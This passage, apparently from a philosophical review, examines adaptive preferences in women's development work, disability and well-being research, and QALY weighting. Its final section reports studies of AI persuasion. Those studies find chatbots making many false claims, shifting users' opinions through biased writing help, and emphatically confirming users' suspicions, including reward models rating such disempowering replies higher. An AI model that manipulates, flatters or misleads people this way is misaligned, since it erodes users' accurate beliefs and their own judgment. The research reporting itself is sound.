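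The worker and the women then discuss what would make the bargain unnecessary, such as a grain ration in the women's own names and paid work near the village. The worker asks what the husbands would do, because extra income can make a woman's life worse. Khader discusses women whose earnings led to more violence at home, and she argues that income empowers people only if it helps them flourish. The reviewer replies that the answer is to raise women's incomes and also reduce the violence. So the women might ask for the ration first, and for help against violent husbands before anyone starts a job. Six months later, the worker weighs everyone again and asks whether the plan needs changing.

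During these talks, one woman says she really thinks women deserve less food. The worker can still talk to her about what she wants for her children. The nutrition officer could do the same with the woman who eats last, starting from her wish for her granddaughter.

Agarwal's account shows how badly an outsider can misread a deferential answer, but some of the women may still have accepted the rule about food. People often break rules they believe in, so a woman could eat in secret and feel she was doing wrong.

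### How other people judge a woman who stays

Khader also denies that accepting mistreatment shows a lack of agency. She discusses women who see beatings as good for unruly wives, citing Jakobsen's (2014) research from Tanzania. A woman who accepts violence because she wants to be a good wife is still pursuing a goal, and doing so may even protect her within an unjust marriage.

Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) tested how lay people judge such women in the survey *Adaptive Preferences*. Respondents read about a woman enduring domestic violence, in versions set in different cultures, and answered questions about her attitudes, what she should do and who was to blame. They often thought the woman had adapted, yet tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and expressive of her identity. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Respondents' gender and politics affected their judgments,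 but the researchers found no effect of the cultural setting.

These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary people equate adaptation with irrationality, and they fit Khader's view that people with adapted preferences can still reason well. They provide no evidence about what women in violent marriages think. Given the tendency to blame the victim, an agency report that says only that a woman stayed freely may lead some readers to conclude that the violence is her fault. The worker writing the report should also describe what would have happened if she had left.

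The survey found no cultural effect, which is mildly reassuring about the habit of treating foreign women as dupes, though respondents may have been careful not to appear prejudiced. In *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the introduction to the volume that contains the survey, Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024) note that the limits of vignettes have increased interest in other methods, including ones that let participants explain themselves more fully. Respondents also could not ask the woman in the vignette anything, and Khader thinks nobody should diagnose an adaptive preference without questioning the person.

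### Whether anyone can check the third condition

The 2011 definition requires only that we believe someone might be persuaded to change her preference. This is too easy to satisfy, since a skilled speaker or a persuasive AI system might talk people out of almost anything. In her chapter for Drydyk and Keleher, Khader instead describes a preference that the person *would* reverse in better conditions. This is a definite prediction, which a worker can sometimes check.

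In an invented example, 60% of women in each of two similar groups of villages say wives should eat less than husbands. An agency gives the women in one group their own grain. Three years later, 25% of the women in that group still say so, compared with 45% in the other. The 20-point difference suggests that secure food changed some women's minds, though the fall in the second group shows that opinion was changing anyway. But the comparison can't identify the women who would have changed their minds without the grain, so it is better evidence about the villages than about any particular woman.

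The 25% who did not change are a problem for the test. Perhaps their preference was never inappropriately adaptive, or perhaps three years of secure grain were not enough to change it. A worker who suspects adaptation can always say that conditions have not improved enough, so she should decide in advance which improvements, lasting how long, would lead her to drop that suspicion.

*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still preferred subordination to men after getting small loans that were supposed to empower them. Khader calls a related pattern the "self-subordination social recognition paradox", which suggests one explanation. A woman may win other people's respect by subordinating herself, in which case a loan improves her finances but leaves her with a strong reason to defer to men. The third condition would then require a change in how her neighbours treat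 her, which is much harder for an agency to bring about or measure.

It is also unclear why the condition belongs in a definition based on well-being. Two women could be equally hungry and in the same health, even though only one would eat more if she had the chance. The obvious reason to treat them differently is that the other woman's preference seems more fully her own, but that reason concerns autonomy, which Khader wanted to leave out of the definition. She could reply that an agency should not waste effort on preferences that better conditions would not change. That would help the agency decide where to work, but not how much weight to give either woman's approval.

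Khader admits that some people do not prefer flourishing and are the difficult cases for her theory. The reviewer suggests asking how their preferences reinforce the oppression of others. For instance, a mother's acceptance of hunger may teach her daughters to go hungry. This gives an agency a reason to act for the daughters without claiming to know better than the mother what is good for her.

### Deliberating as unequals

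The worker controls the money and can leave the village whenever she likes. The women may therefore tell her whatever will keep the project going, as they do with their husbands to keep receiving grain. Khader recognizes this inequality and wants workers to learn how to listen to people unlike themselves. She also wants deprived people to gain more power in public decisions, since adaptive preferences exist partly because political conditions favour the rich and powerful. Powerful people rarely have to explain their preferences to a development worker, and Khader calls for research on how luxury and advantage distort those preferences.

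A worker cannot make the parties equal, but she can reduce the effects of their inequality. She can promise that the food will arrive whatever the women say, and keep the promise. She can meet poorer women separately from richer ones, and invite them to question what the agency wants, including why it prefers some projects to others. She should also record how the women have changed her own mind. If months of talks have changed many of their views and none of hers, she has probably been persuading them instead of deliberating with them.

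Deliberation is unsuitable for the sacred values that *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* describes, even when the participants are equals. If fasting is sacred to a community, a development worker may do better to improve the food supply without challenging the value.

### Agreement on basics and disagreement beyond them

People from very different cultures can agree that hunger and assault are bad for a person, so Khader's idea of flourishing works well where these are the problem. It helps less when two basic goods conflict. The woman who risks HIV needs both health and security, and Khader's standard is too vague to rank them. Often the worker doesn't need a ranking, because the worker should be looking for something that would spare her the choice, such as an income of her own. If nothing can, the standard gives the worker no grounds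 for overruling her.

Unequal pay is a harder case. If Jayamma's wages were enough to feed and house her, her acceptance of them may have been consistent with *basic* flourishing, in which case it fails Khader's first condition. Khader could make equal standing part of basic flourishing, but many employers and husbands would reject that standard, and Jayamma herself might too, so it could hardly be the common ground from which deliberation begins. An assessor who wants to discount her acceptance of her pay would do better to argue directly that her employer owed her the same wage as a man.

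## Disability and adaptation: when discounting goes wrong

Khader warns development workers against mistaking an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. People often make this mistake about disability. They expect life in a wheelchair or on dialysis to be miserable, and when someone who lives that way says her life is good, they attribute her answer to adaptation. The *disability paradox* is the gap between the high quality of life many disabled people report and the low quality others expect them to have.

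Disability is a useful case for checking the tests for discounting because researchers have surveyed many people before and after they became disabled. A test is too strict if it leads an assessor to dismiss reports that the evidence supports.

### What disabled people report

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Both good and poor ratings depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on how well people got on with those around them.

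The figure of 54.3% is high only compared with what outsiders expect. *Disability and Well-Being*, an entry for the *International Encyclopaedia of Ethics*, compares it with the 80–85% of people without disabilities who say they are satisfied or very satisfied. The two figures come from differently worded answers, so the gap is approximate. Still, the interviews are evidence against the belief that serious disability nearly always ruins a life, though they don't support the claim that it makes no difference.

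People may also overstate their happiness in an interview, perhaps because they don't want their carers to think of them as complainers. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this by asking about mood at random moments. They studied 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a palmtop computer for a week. For most of them, it beeped once in each 90-minute period of the day, and they rated how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

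The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The groups also did not differ significantly in pain, tiredness or satisfaction with life as a whole. Yet the patients rated their health much lower than the healthy people rated theirs, so their good mood did not depend on ignoring their illness.

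Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis underestimated how well the patients had adapted to it. According to The Psychologist, the patients made a similar error when they predicted that they would have been in a much better mood if they had never had kidney disease.

Healthy people also misjudged their own moods. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* reports that, before the week began, patients estimated their mood in a typical week at 0.78 and healthy people estimated theirs at 0.67. Patients slightly overestimated their moods, while healthy people underestimated theirs by about twice as much.

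The study's main weakness is its sample. Only 35% of the patients approached agreed to join, and the researchers dropped those who answered fewer than 40% of the prompts. They gave a mood questionnaire to most who declined, but many said they were too tired from treatment to fill it in. The results may therefore be more accurate for patients who were coping well than for dialysis patients in general.

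### Following people into disability

Riis and colleagues had no record of the patients' moods before their illness, so they could not directly observe *hedonic adaptation*, the return of reported happiness or satisfaction towards its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances.

In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, 29 paralysed accident victims looked back and rated their happiness before the accident at 4.41 out of 5. About a year after the accident, they rated their happiness at 2.96, which was much lower but still above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Many people believe the study proved that paralysed accident victims become as happy as they were before, but Hiller (2023), in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, points out that the researchers did not find this.

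Household panels provide better evidence because they interview the same people year after year. The psychologist Richard Lucas used a German and a British panel to follow people before and after they became disabled. Hiller reports that Germans with mild disabilities became only slightly less satisfied with their lives, while those with moderate to severe disabilities became much less satisfied and stayed that way for the next five years. After Lucas allowed for changes in employment and income, disabled people were still half a standard deviation below their earlier level of satisfaction. In a bell-shaped distribution, a fall of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 31st.

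Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found considerable recovery in the same two panels. They counted people as disabled only if they were unable to work. On the British scale of 1 to 7, people without disabilities had an average satisfaction of 5.28. The average was 4.69 for disabled people who could still manage everyday activities such as dressing and climbing stairs, and 4.05 for those who could not manage one or more of these activities. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated that adaptation restores about 50% of the satisfaction lost to a moderate disability and about 30% of that lost to a severe one.

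Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that they disagree with Lucas because their statistical methods differ from his, though they say they cannot be certain. They compare each person only with herself in other years, whereas they think Lucas also relied on differences between people. Comparing people with themselves suits the question better, since those who become disabled may already have been less satisfied than others.

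Of the researchers Hiller reviews, only Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez found no significant loss after five years. He kept people in the sample after they were no longer disabled, and 63% of those he counted as disabled had only reported poor health two years in a row. Many of them may simply have got better. In an Australian panel, by contrast, satisfaction fell sharply and did not recover, although by the ninth year people were no less satisfied with their incomes.

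Hiller concludes that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives but report lower well-being on average than other people. Some of this gap comes from how societies treat them. In two studies by Eric Emerson and colleagues, social and economic circumstances accounted for 54% to 74% of the gap, depending on the country and the measure. A survey of 21 European countries found a gap in every country, but it was smaller in richer countries with better social support. Pain and poor sleep also lower well-being in several conditions, and Hiller doubts that better treatment by society would remove their effects entirely.

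Averages conceal large differences between conditions. In some studies, adults with spina bifida or cerebral palsy were as satisfied as anyone else, perhaps because people who have been disabled since birth build their plans around their disability. People with spinal cord injuries or Parkinson's disease reported a lower quality of life than others. The results for spina bifida need some caution, because many people born with it die young and surveys of adults leave them out.

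When Hiller wrote his review, there was no meta-analysis of disability in general. He restated his conclusions in *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), adding that well-being usually falls dramatically in the first years of a disability and then recovers only in part. *Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities*, a recent study of people living alone, found higher satisfaction among those who accepted their disability, those who had less financial hardship, and those who got the help they needed with daily tasks. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether acceptance made them more satisfied or satisfaction made acceptance easier.

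An assessor who expects a disabled person to be unhappy will usually be wrong. But if she assumes that everyone's happiness recovers completely, she will be wrong about many people with severe disabilities.

### What changes when people adapt

Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that psychologists have modelled hedonic adaptation too closely on the senses, as if people got used to paralysis the way they get used to a loud noise. Reported satisfaction can recover for several different reasons. The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes two examples from the writer Tom Shakespeare: a paralysed person may use a wheelchair to get about, and someone who used to want a ten-mile ramble may become content with half a mile. Only the rambler has started to want less, since the wheelchair user has found another way to do what they wanted.

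Whether such changes make a life better depends on what makes any life good. Hedonists think good experiences make a life good. Desire theorists think getting what one wants does. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The table applies these theories to Marion, an invented rock climber who loses the use of her legs. It extends an analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026).

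| What changes | Example | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Marion learns to travel by wheelchair | Better if she is less frustrated | Better, because she can go where she wants | Better, because she is more independent |
| Goals | She gives up climbing and joins a choir | Better if she enjoys it | Better, because she can get more of what she wants | Depends on whether singing is as valuable as climbing |
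| Comparisons | She compares herself with other patients instead of climbers | Better if it cheers her up | No better in itself | No better, unless happiness is on the list |
| Feelings | Her discomfort bothers her less | Better | Better if she wanted relief | No better, unless happiness is on the list |
| Use of the scale | She now calls "7" what she used to call "5" | No better | No better | No better |

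If Marion has only changed how she uses the scale, her rating has risen without any improvement in her life. Researchers can look for such changes with anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same imaginary people. The mood reports in the dialysis study, though prompted by random beeps, could not rule them out, since a patient's "slightly pleasant" might have described a duller feeling than a healthy person's. The distinction is also less clear in practice than in the table. Klausen and colleagues note that how people judge their lives can affect how they feel, so someone who starts describing her life more favourably may come to enjoy it more.

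New goals are the most disputed change, because the fox in the sour grapes fable also gave up a goal he couldn't reach. But he found nothing to replace the grapes. Schroeder (2015), in *Health, Disability, and Well-Being*, argues that whether people are worse off for losing an ability depends on what they do instead. If the film you wanted to see is sold out, you might see a better one. He accepts that a good substitute isn't guaranteed, and that a clarinettist with arthritis may never find anything as fulfilling as playing in her orchestra.

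An assessor can often learn more about these changes from what people do than from how satisfied they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who at 42 was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food. She ran a therapy practice, owned her home, served on several boards, made art by mouth and took her blender out to dinner with friends. She may have picked the most flattering details, but an assessor could check most of them. They are also achievements and relationships that both a hedonist and an objective-list theorist would count toward her well-being.

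### Whether disabled people's reports beg for an explanation

The philosopher Dan Brock accepts that disabled people may be satisfied with their lives, partly because they have adapted. He thinks that serious disabilities can still keep people from valuable activities, making their lives less rich and giving them less control over how they live. On his view, someone can report her satisfaction accurately and still be worse off than she would be without the disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Murray, who compared reported illness in Kerala and the United States, suspects that disability distorts people's preferences by restricting their options, much as the fox in the fable stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach.

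Elizabeth Barnes replies in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a *mere difference*, meaning that it does not by itself make people worse off, although an unjust society may make their lives harder. Her main objection is to Nussbaum's account, on which a preference is adaptive because it settles for something bad. A critic who calls a disabled person's contentment adaptive in this sense must already assume that disability is bad, which is what Barnes disputes.

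This objection is strong against anyone who dismisses disabled people's reports without further argument. It is weaker against Brock, who can name the activities a person has lost and explain why they matter. He would still have to show that nothing she does now is as valuable, and Panzarino's life suggests how hard that might be. Barnes's charge also does not apply to Elster's account, which makes no assumption about disability. However, adaptation alone is not a reason to discount a preference.

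Mitchell's *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences* (2018) considers the main accounts of adaptive preferences and argues that none of them shows patients' preferences to be irrational. Mitchell holds that adaptation is often just the ordinary human ability to respond to a changed environment, and concludes that health policy should not discount patients' preferences. This conclusion needs a further step, because a rational preference can still be a poor guide to what people are owed, as Begon's distinction between well-being and justice shows.

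The procedural tests mostly give Marion's love of singing full weight. She endorses it, and learning that she took up singing because she could no longer climb need not spoil it for her. Only Elster's requirement that people be free to do otherwise wrongly counts against it, since she is not free to climb. Enoch's test distinguishes her love of singing from preferences shaped by injustice. If a fall paralysed her, no injustice shaped her new interest. But if she also stopped wanting to work because employers refused to install ramps, injustice did shape that change, and her acceptance of unemployment deserves less weight than her love of singing. Marion's case gives no reason to trust approval that someone produced on purpose, because nobody paralysed her to make her like singing.

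### How far to trust what disabled people say

Barnes also argues that dismissing disabled people's reports can be a *testimonial injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for cases in which prejudice makes a listener give someone's word too little credit. Barnes points out that majorities have often been wrong about the lives of women, gay people and racial minorities, and so should distrust their intuitions about disability. Even people with professional experience can make such errors. The Independent Living Institute cites a 1990 study in which hospital staff consistently overestimated how depressed their patients with spinal cord injuries were.

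Barnes adds that if critics could explain away disabled people's contentment as adaptation, they could do the same to a gay man who is happy to be gay. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, thinks this objection proves less than it seems to. A critic who believes that disability is bad and being gay is not can apply the explanation only to disability. Barnes's argument from past mistakes also extends to a hermit who says that he loses nothing by having no friends, since he too belongs to a minority, yet many people who trust disabled people's reports would not believe him.

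Marsh suggests looking at exactly what someone claims. If a deaf woman says she values being deaf, she knows this better than a stranger does, and refusing to believe her seems unjust. If she says she would have been no happier with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has never lived. The dialysis patients appear to have got a similar comparison wrong, although they erred in the opposite direction, by thinking that health would have made them much happier. And if she says disabled people in general are no worse off than others, her own experience can't settle this, because other disabled people disagree. Marsh quotes a woman with brittle bones who says she is happy but hates her disability, and cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome (almost complete paralysis), 58% of whom did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

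Marsh still thinks people should be more trusting of disabled people's reports about their lives, for two reasons. First, if adaptation hides from disabled people how bad their lives are, it probably hides the same thing from everyone, since everyone adapts to disappointment, illness and loss. An assessor who doubts only disabled people's reports is therefore inconsistent. Second, an assessor whose doubts are mistaken risks hurting and disrespecting people. Neither reason shows that a particular report is true, but both require the assessor to explain why she doubts that report and not others.

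### Nussbaum's change of wording

A substantive test can also wrongly discount preferences if its standard is too narrow. Early versions of Nussbaum's list included the ability "to use the five senses". She also held that nobody can flourish without everything on the list, so her view implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. From about 2000 she worded the item more broadly, and by 2006 it read "being able to use the senses, to imagine, to think, to reason". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she intends this to cover any combination of senses.

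The new wording fits what blind and deaf people say about their lives. A blind woman who loves music has a rich sensory life, but the old wording would have required an assessor to treat her satisfaction as an adaptation to deprivation. It wrongly equated one way of getting something valuable with the valuable thing itself.

Broader wording can also cause problems, because there is no agreed rule for how broad an item should be. "Hearing music" would exclude deaf people, while "having some pleasant experience" would exclude almost nobody. A government could use a very broad item to excuse neglect, for example by saying that deaf children without sign-language teachers can still enjoy paintings. The philosophers David Wasserman and Adrienne Asch, who defend the view that people can reach the same goods by different routes, recognize that someone with fewer routes to a good may have to work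 harder for it and can lose it more easily. A blind music lover who becomes deaf loses far more than a sighted one does, so an assessor should ask how secure someone's way of life is as well as how good it is now.

### Who should say how bad a condition is

Health services often compare treatments by the *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs) they provide. A year in full health is worth one QALY, and a year in poorer health is worth a fraction of one. The fraction, or quality weight, depends on whom the health service asks. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39. (The *International Encyclopaedia of Ethics* entry gives 0.52 and 0.32 for the same study, which is a slightly larger gap.)

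Suppose a health service will pay up to $60,000 per QALY and is considering two treatments that each cost $300,000 per patient. One is dialysis, which gives ten more years of life to people who would otherwise die immediately. The other is a cure, which gives ten years in full health to people who would otherwise spend those years on dialysis.

| | Patients' weight (0.56) | Public's weight (0.39) |
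|---|---|---|
| QALYs from dialysis | 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 |
| Cost per QALY | about $53,600 | about $76,900 |
| QALYs from the cure | 10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4 | 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 |
| Cost per QALY | about $68,200 | about $49,200 |

If the health service used the patients' weight for life on dialysis, it would pay for dialysis but refuse the cure. If it used the public's lower weight, it would pay for the cure but let people die for lack of dialysis. Neither weight is better for patients in every decision, because rating life on dialysis highly makes it more worthwhile to keep patients alive but less worthwhile to cure them.

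Mitchell's argument and the evidence that healthy people forecast badly both favour the patients' weight. Healthy people may forecast badly because of the *focusing illusion*, in which people who imagine losing an arm think about the loss and forget the books, friends and walks that would stay the same. This might explain why even people who used to be disabled underestimate how well disabled people live, although Riis and colleagues cite evidence that makes the illusion a less plausible explanation. Someone who agrees with Brock could defend a lower weight on the grounds that lost activities matter however people feel. But the public's 0.39 may combine that judgment with a mistaken forecast of misery, and the health service should not base its decision on that forecast.

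A health service can't correct for adaptation by subtracting a standard amount from patients' ratings, because in some studies, such as the Indian study of described health states, patients give lower ratings than non-patients do.

Using mood alone would be even worse. If the health service based its weight on the small difference that Riis and colleagues measured, a cure for kidney failure would seem worth almost nothing, although it would free patients from about nine hours of treatment a week and a strict diet. The health service could instead use different measures for different decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to supplement quality weights with a measure that treats all years of life as equal. By that measure, dialysis would cost $30,000 per year of life regardless of who supplied the quality weight, and a low opinion of life on dialysis would be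 no reason to let patients die. When deciding on the cure, the health service could ask patients what they would do with the extra time and freedom.

### Rules for an assessor

The evidence on disability supports these rules for judging other contented people whose lives look bad from outside:

- Before explaining why people are happier than you expected, check your expectation. Ask people who live with the condition what they do all day, and measure their mood as well as their overall satisfaction if you can.
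- Find a reason for thinking the condition bad that does not depend on calling people's contentment adaptive. Pain, lost sleep and an employer's refusal to install a ramp are such reasons. Your own horror at the thought of the condition is not.
- Find out what has changed. A new skill is no reason to discount someone's satisfaction. A new way of using the scale is a reason to correct the number, but not to doubt her judgment in general.
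- Trust people most about what they value in their own lives. Look for panel data before accepting anyone's claim, disabled or not, about how happy they would have been in a different life.
- Apply the same standard to people whose lives you find normal. If you would not discount a new father's contentment because he has stopped wanting to go out in the evenings, you need a further reason to discount Marion's because she has stopped wanting to climb.
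- If people who seem to be living well fail a substantive test, check whether its standard names something everyone needs or only the usual way of getting it.
- Do not use people's satisfaction as a reason to withhold help. Marion can love her life and still be entitled to a ramp.

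## What is known about AI's power to change what people approve of

People can now use AI systems to change other people's opinions on purpose, whereas nobody planned Marion's love of singing. An AI system can do this by giving someone reasons, or selective or false information. It may also influence her because she has come to depend on it emotionally, or because months of use slowly shape what she notices, does and values. Researchers have tested the effects of arguments and false claims in experiments with tens of thousands of people. They know much less about the effects of emotional dependence and prolonged use, which seem more likely to change how people feel about their lives as a whole.

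### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about 9 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would raise agreement by about 16 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

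Tailoring arguments to each person, a widely feared technique, added less than half a point on average. Conversation had a larger effect, making OpenAI's GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than it was in a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but its studies were smaller.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, without telling participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. Most of the debaters later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

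| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13–14 |

People are harder to move when they already have firm opinions, as many do about election candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Americans who talked to a model supporting Kamala Harris were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to one supporting Donald Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were 6 to 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts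 ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points.

Most of AI's persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, which suggests that a small part of the change lasts, though the studies used different models and participants.

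People's actions may also change less than their opinions, or for different reasons. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving money to charity, and found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. In the comparison with professional canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser. When the researchers offered participants another £1 four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. An assessor therefore can't infer from people's changed answers that they would vote for an arrangement or make sacrifices to keep it.

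### Reasons, selective facts and false claims

Much of this influence works by giving people reasons, or claims that look like reasons. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to people's moral values did worse than both. In Canada, according to Lin and colleagues, a model arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by about 7 points when it used facts and by 2.5 points when it avoided them.

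AI's advantage over human experts seems to come from how much it can write. In the 2026 comparison, the models replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters.

People who change their minds because of true and relevant claims have learned something. But a persuader can mislead people by choosing which true claims to mention, and checking each claim separately won't reveal what the persuader omitted.

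Many of the claims were also false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in their 2025 experiments as accurate, but for a newer version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model told to invent information was not significantly more persuasive than one told to use facts. But this was a weak test, because telling the model to invent information raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

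In the 2026 comparison, whether people thought a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. An assessor therefore learns little by asking people whether an AI system deceived them. She has to check what the system told them and see whether they still approve once they know which claims were false.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

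The historical tests depend on how people react when they learn where an approval came from, so it matters whether they noticed the influence and whether knowing about the influence weakens it.

People may easily miss influence that comes with help on another task. In an experiment described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who used an AI writing assistant biased towards one side were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of opinionated writing assistants, notes that such effects often occur without writers noticing.

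Jakesch's team thought the change in opinion was probably temporary. According to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), the researchers later explained the experiment to participants and gave them a balanced overview of the debate. This is close to the disclosure that Christman's test requires. Researchers could find out how many participants disowned the opinion by asking them at that point whether they still held it.

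General warnings may do little to change whether people accept AI's writing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers could edit an AI-written paragraph and then choose between the AI's version and their own. Some first had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning about its effects, 23.1% edited the AI's paragraph and 57.8% strictly preferred the AI's writing to their own. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure. Some writers may have accepted a little distortion for clearer prose, so their choice doesn't show that they had adopted the AI's opinion.

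Warnings work better when they give people a reason to distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They also argued back more, but most of the effect remained. In the election experiments, too, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

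*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found a larger benefit from warnings in a task that did not involve opinions. Participants classified samples by the proportion of dark and light cells, and the AI gave some participants wrong recommendations for one kind of sample. In a later phase, people who had been warned about AI errors misclassified 15% of those samples, compared with 24% for people who had received AI help without a warning and 6% for people who had worked without AI.

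These warnings came before the AI influenced people. An assessor using a historical test usually tells people about the influence afterwards, when they may have based other opinions on the one the AI encouraged. Even so, the experiments suggest that many people would keep an opinion after learning that an AI had encouraged it. They might keep it because they had judged the AI's reasons to be good, or because the influence was strong enough to survive disclosure. Colburn would not call the influence covert in either case, so the assessor has to examine the AI's reasons.

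### Agreement and dependence in ordinary use

In ordinary use, AI may influence people more by agreeing with them than by arguing for a chosen position, as it does in the persuasion experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this risk *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm occurred.

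Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Claude seldom invented facts. More often, it emphatically confirmed what users already suspected, for example that someone was spying on them, and they then built on its answer. A chatbot might similarly make someone more satisfied with her life by repeatedly telling her that she was right about it.

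In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted or made value judgments in ways they often seemed to regret. An assessor who relied on ratings could therefore detect harm that users had noticed but would miss harm that went unnoticed.

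The ratings have other limitations. Users chose whether to give them, and each covered a whole conversation, which may also have contained useful advice or comfort. The researchers also could not know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Developers train AI systems on human preferences, so a preference for such replies could affect how the systems behave. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more disempowerment potential. A chatbot could therefore learn to win people's approval in harmful ways without anyone intending it. Elster similarly thought that rulers instil convenient beliefs only when they are not trying to. Approval won this way would not count as engineered, but an assessor would have similar reasons to examine it.

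Some users depended heavily on Claude, treating it as a therapist or romantic partner, or asking it whether to shower or eat first. Among conversations with disempowerment potential, signs of actual harm were more common when users were more attached to or reliant on Claude. This doesn't show that dependence made people easier to influence, because a personal crisis could make someone both more dependent and easier to mislead. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not observe anyone becoming dependent over time.

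### Slow shaping through repeated use

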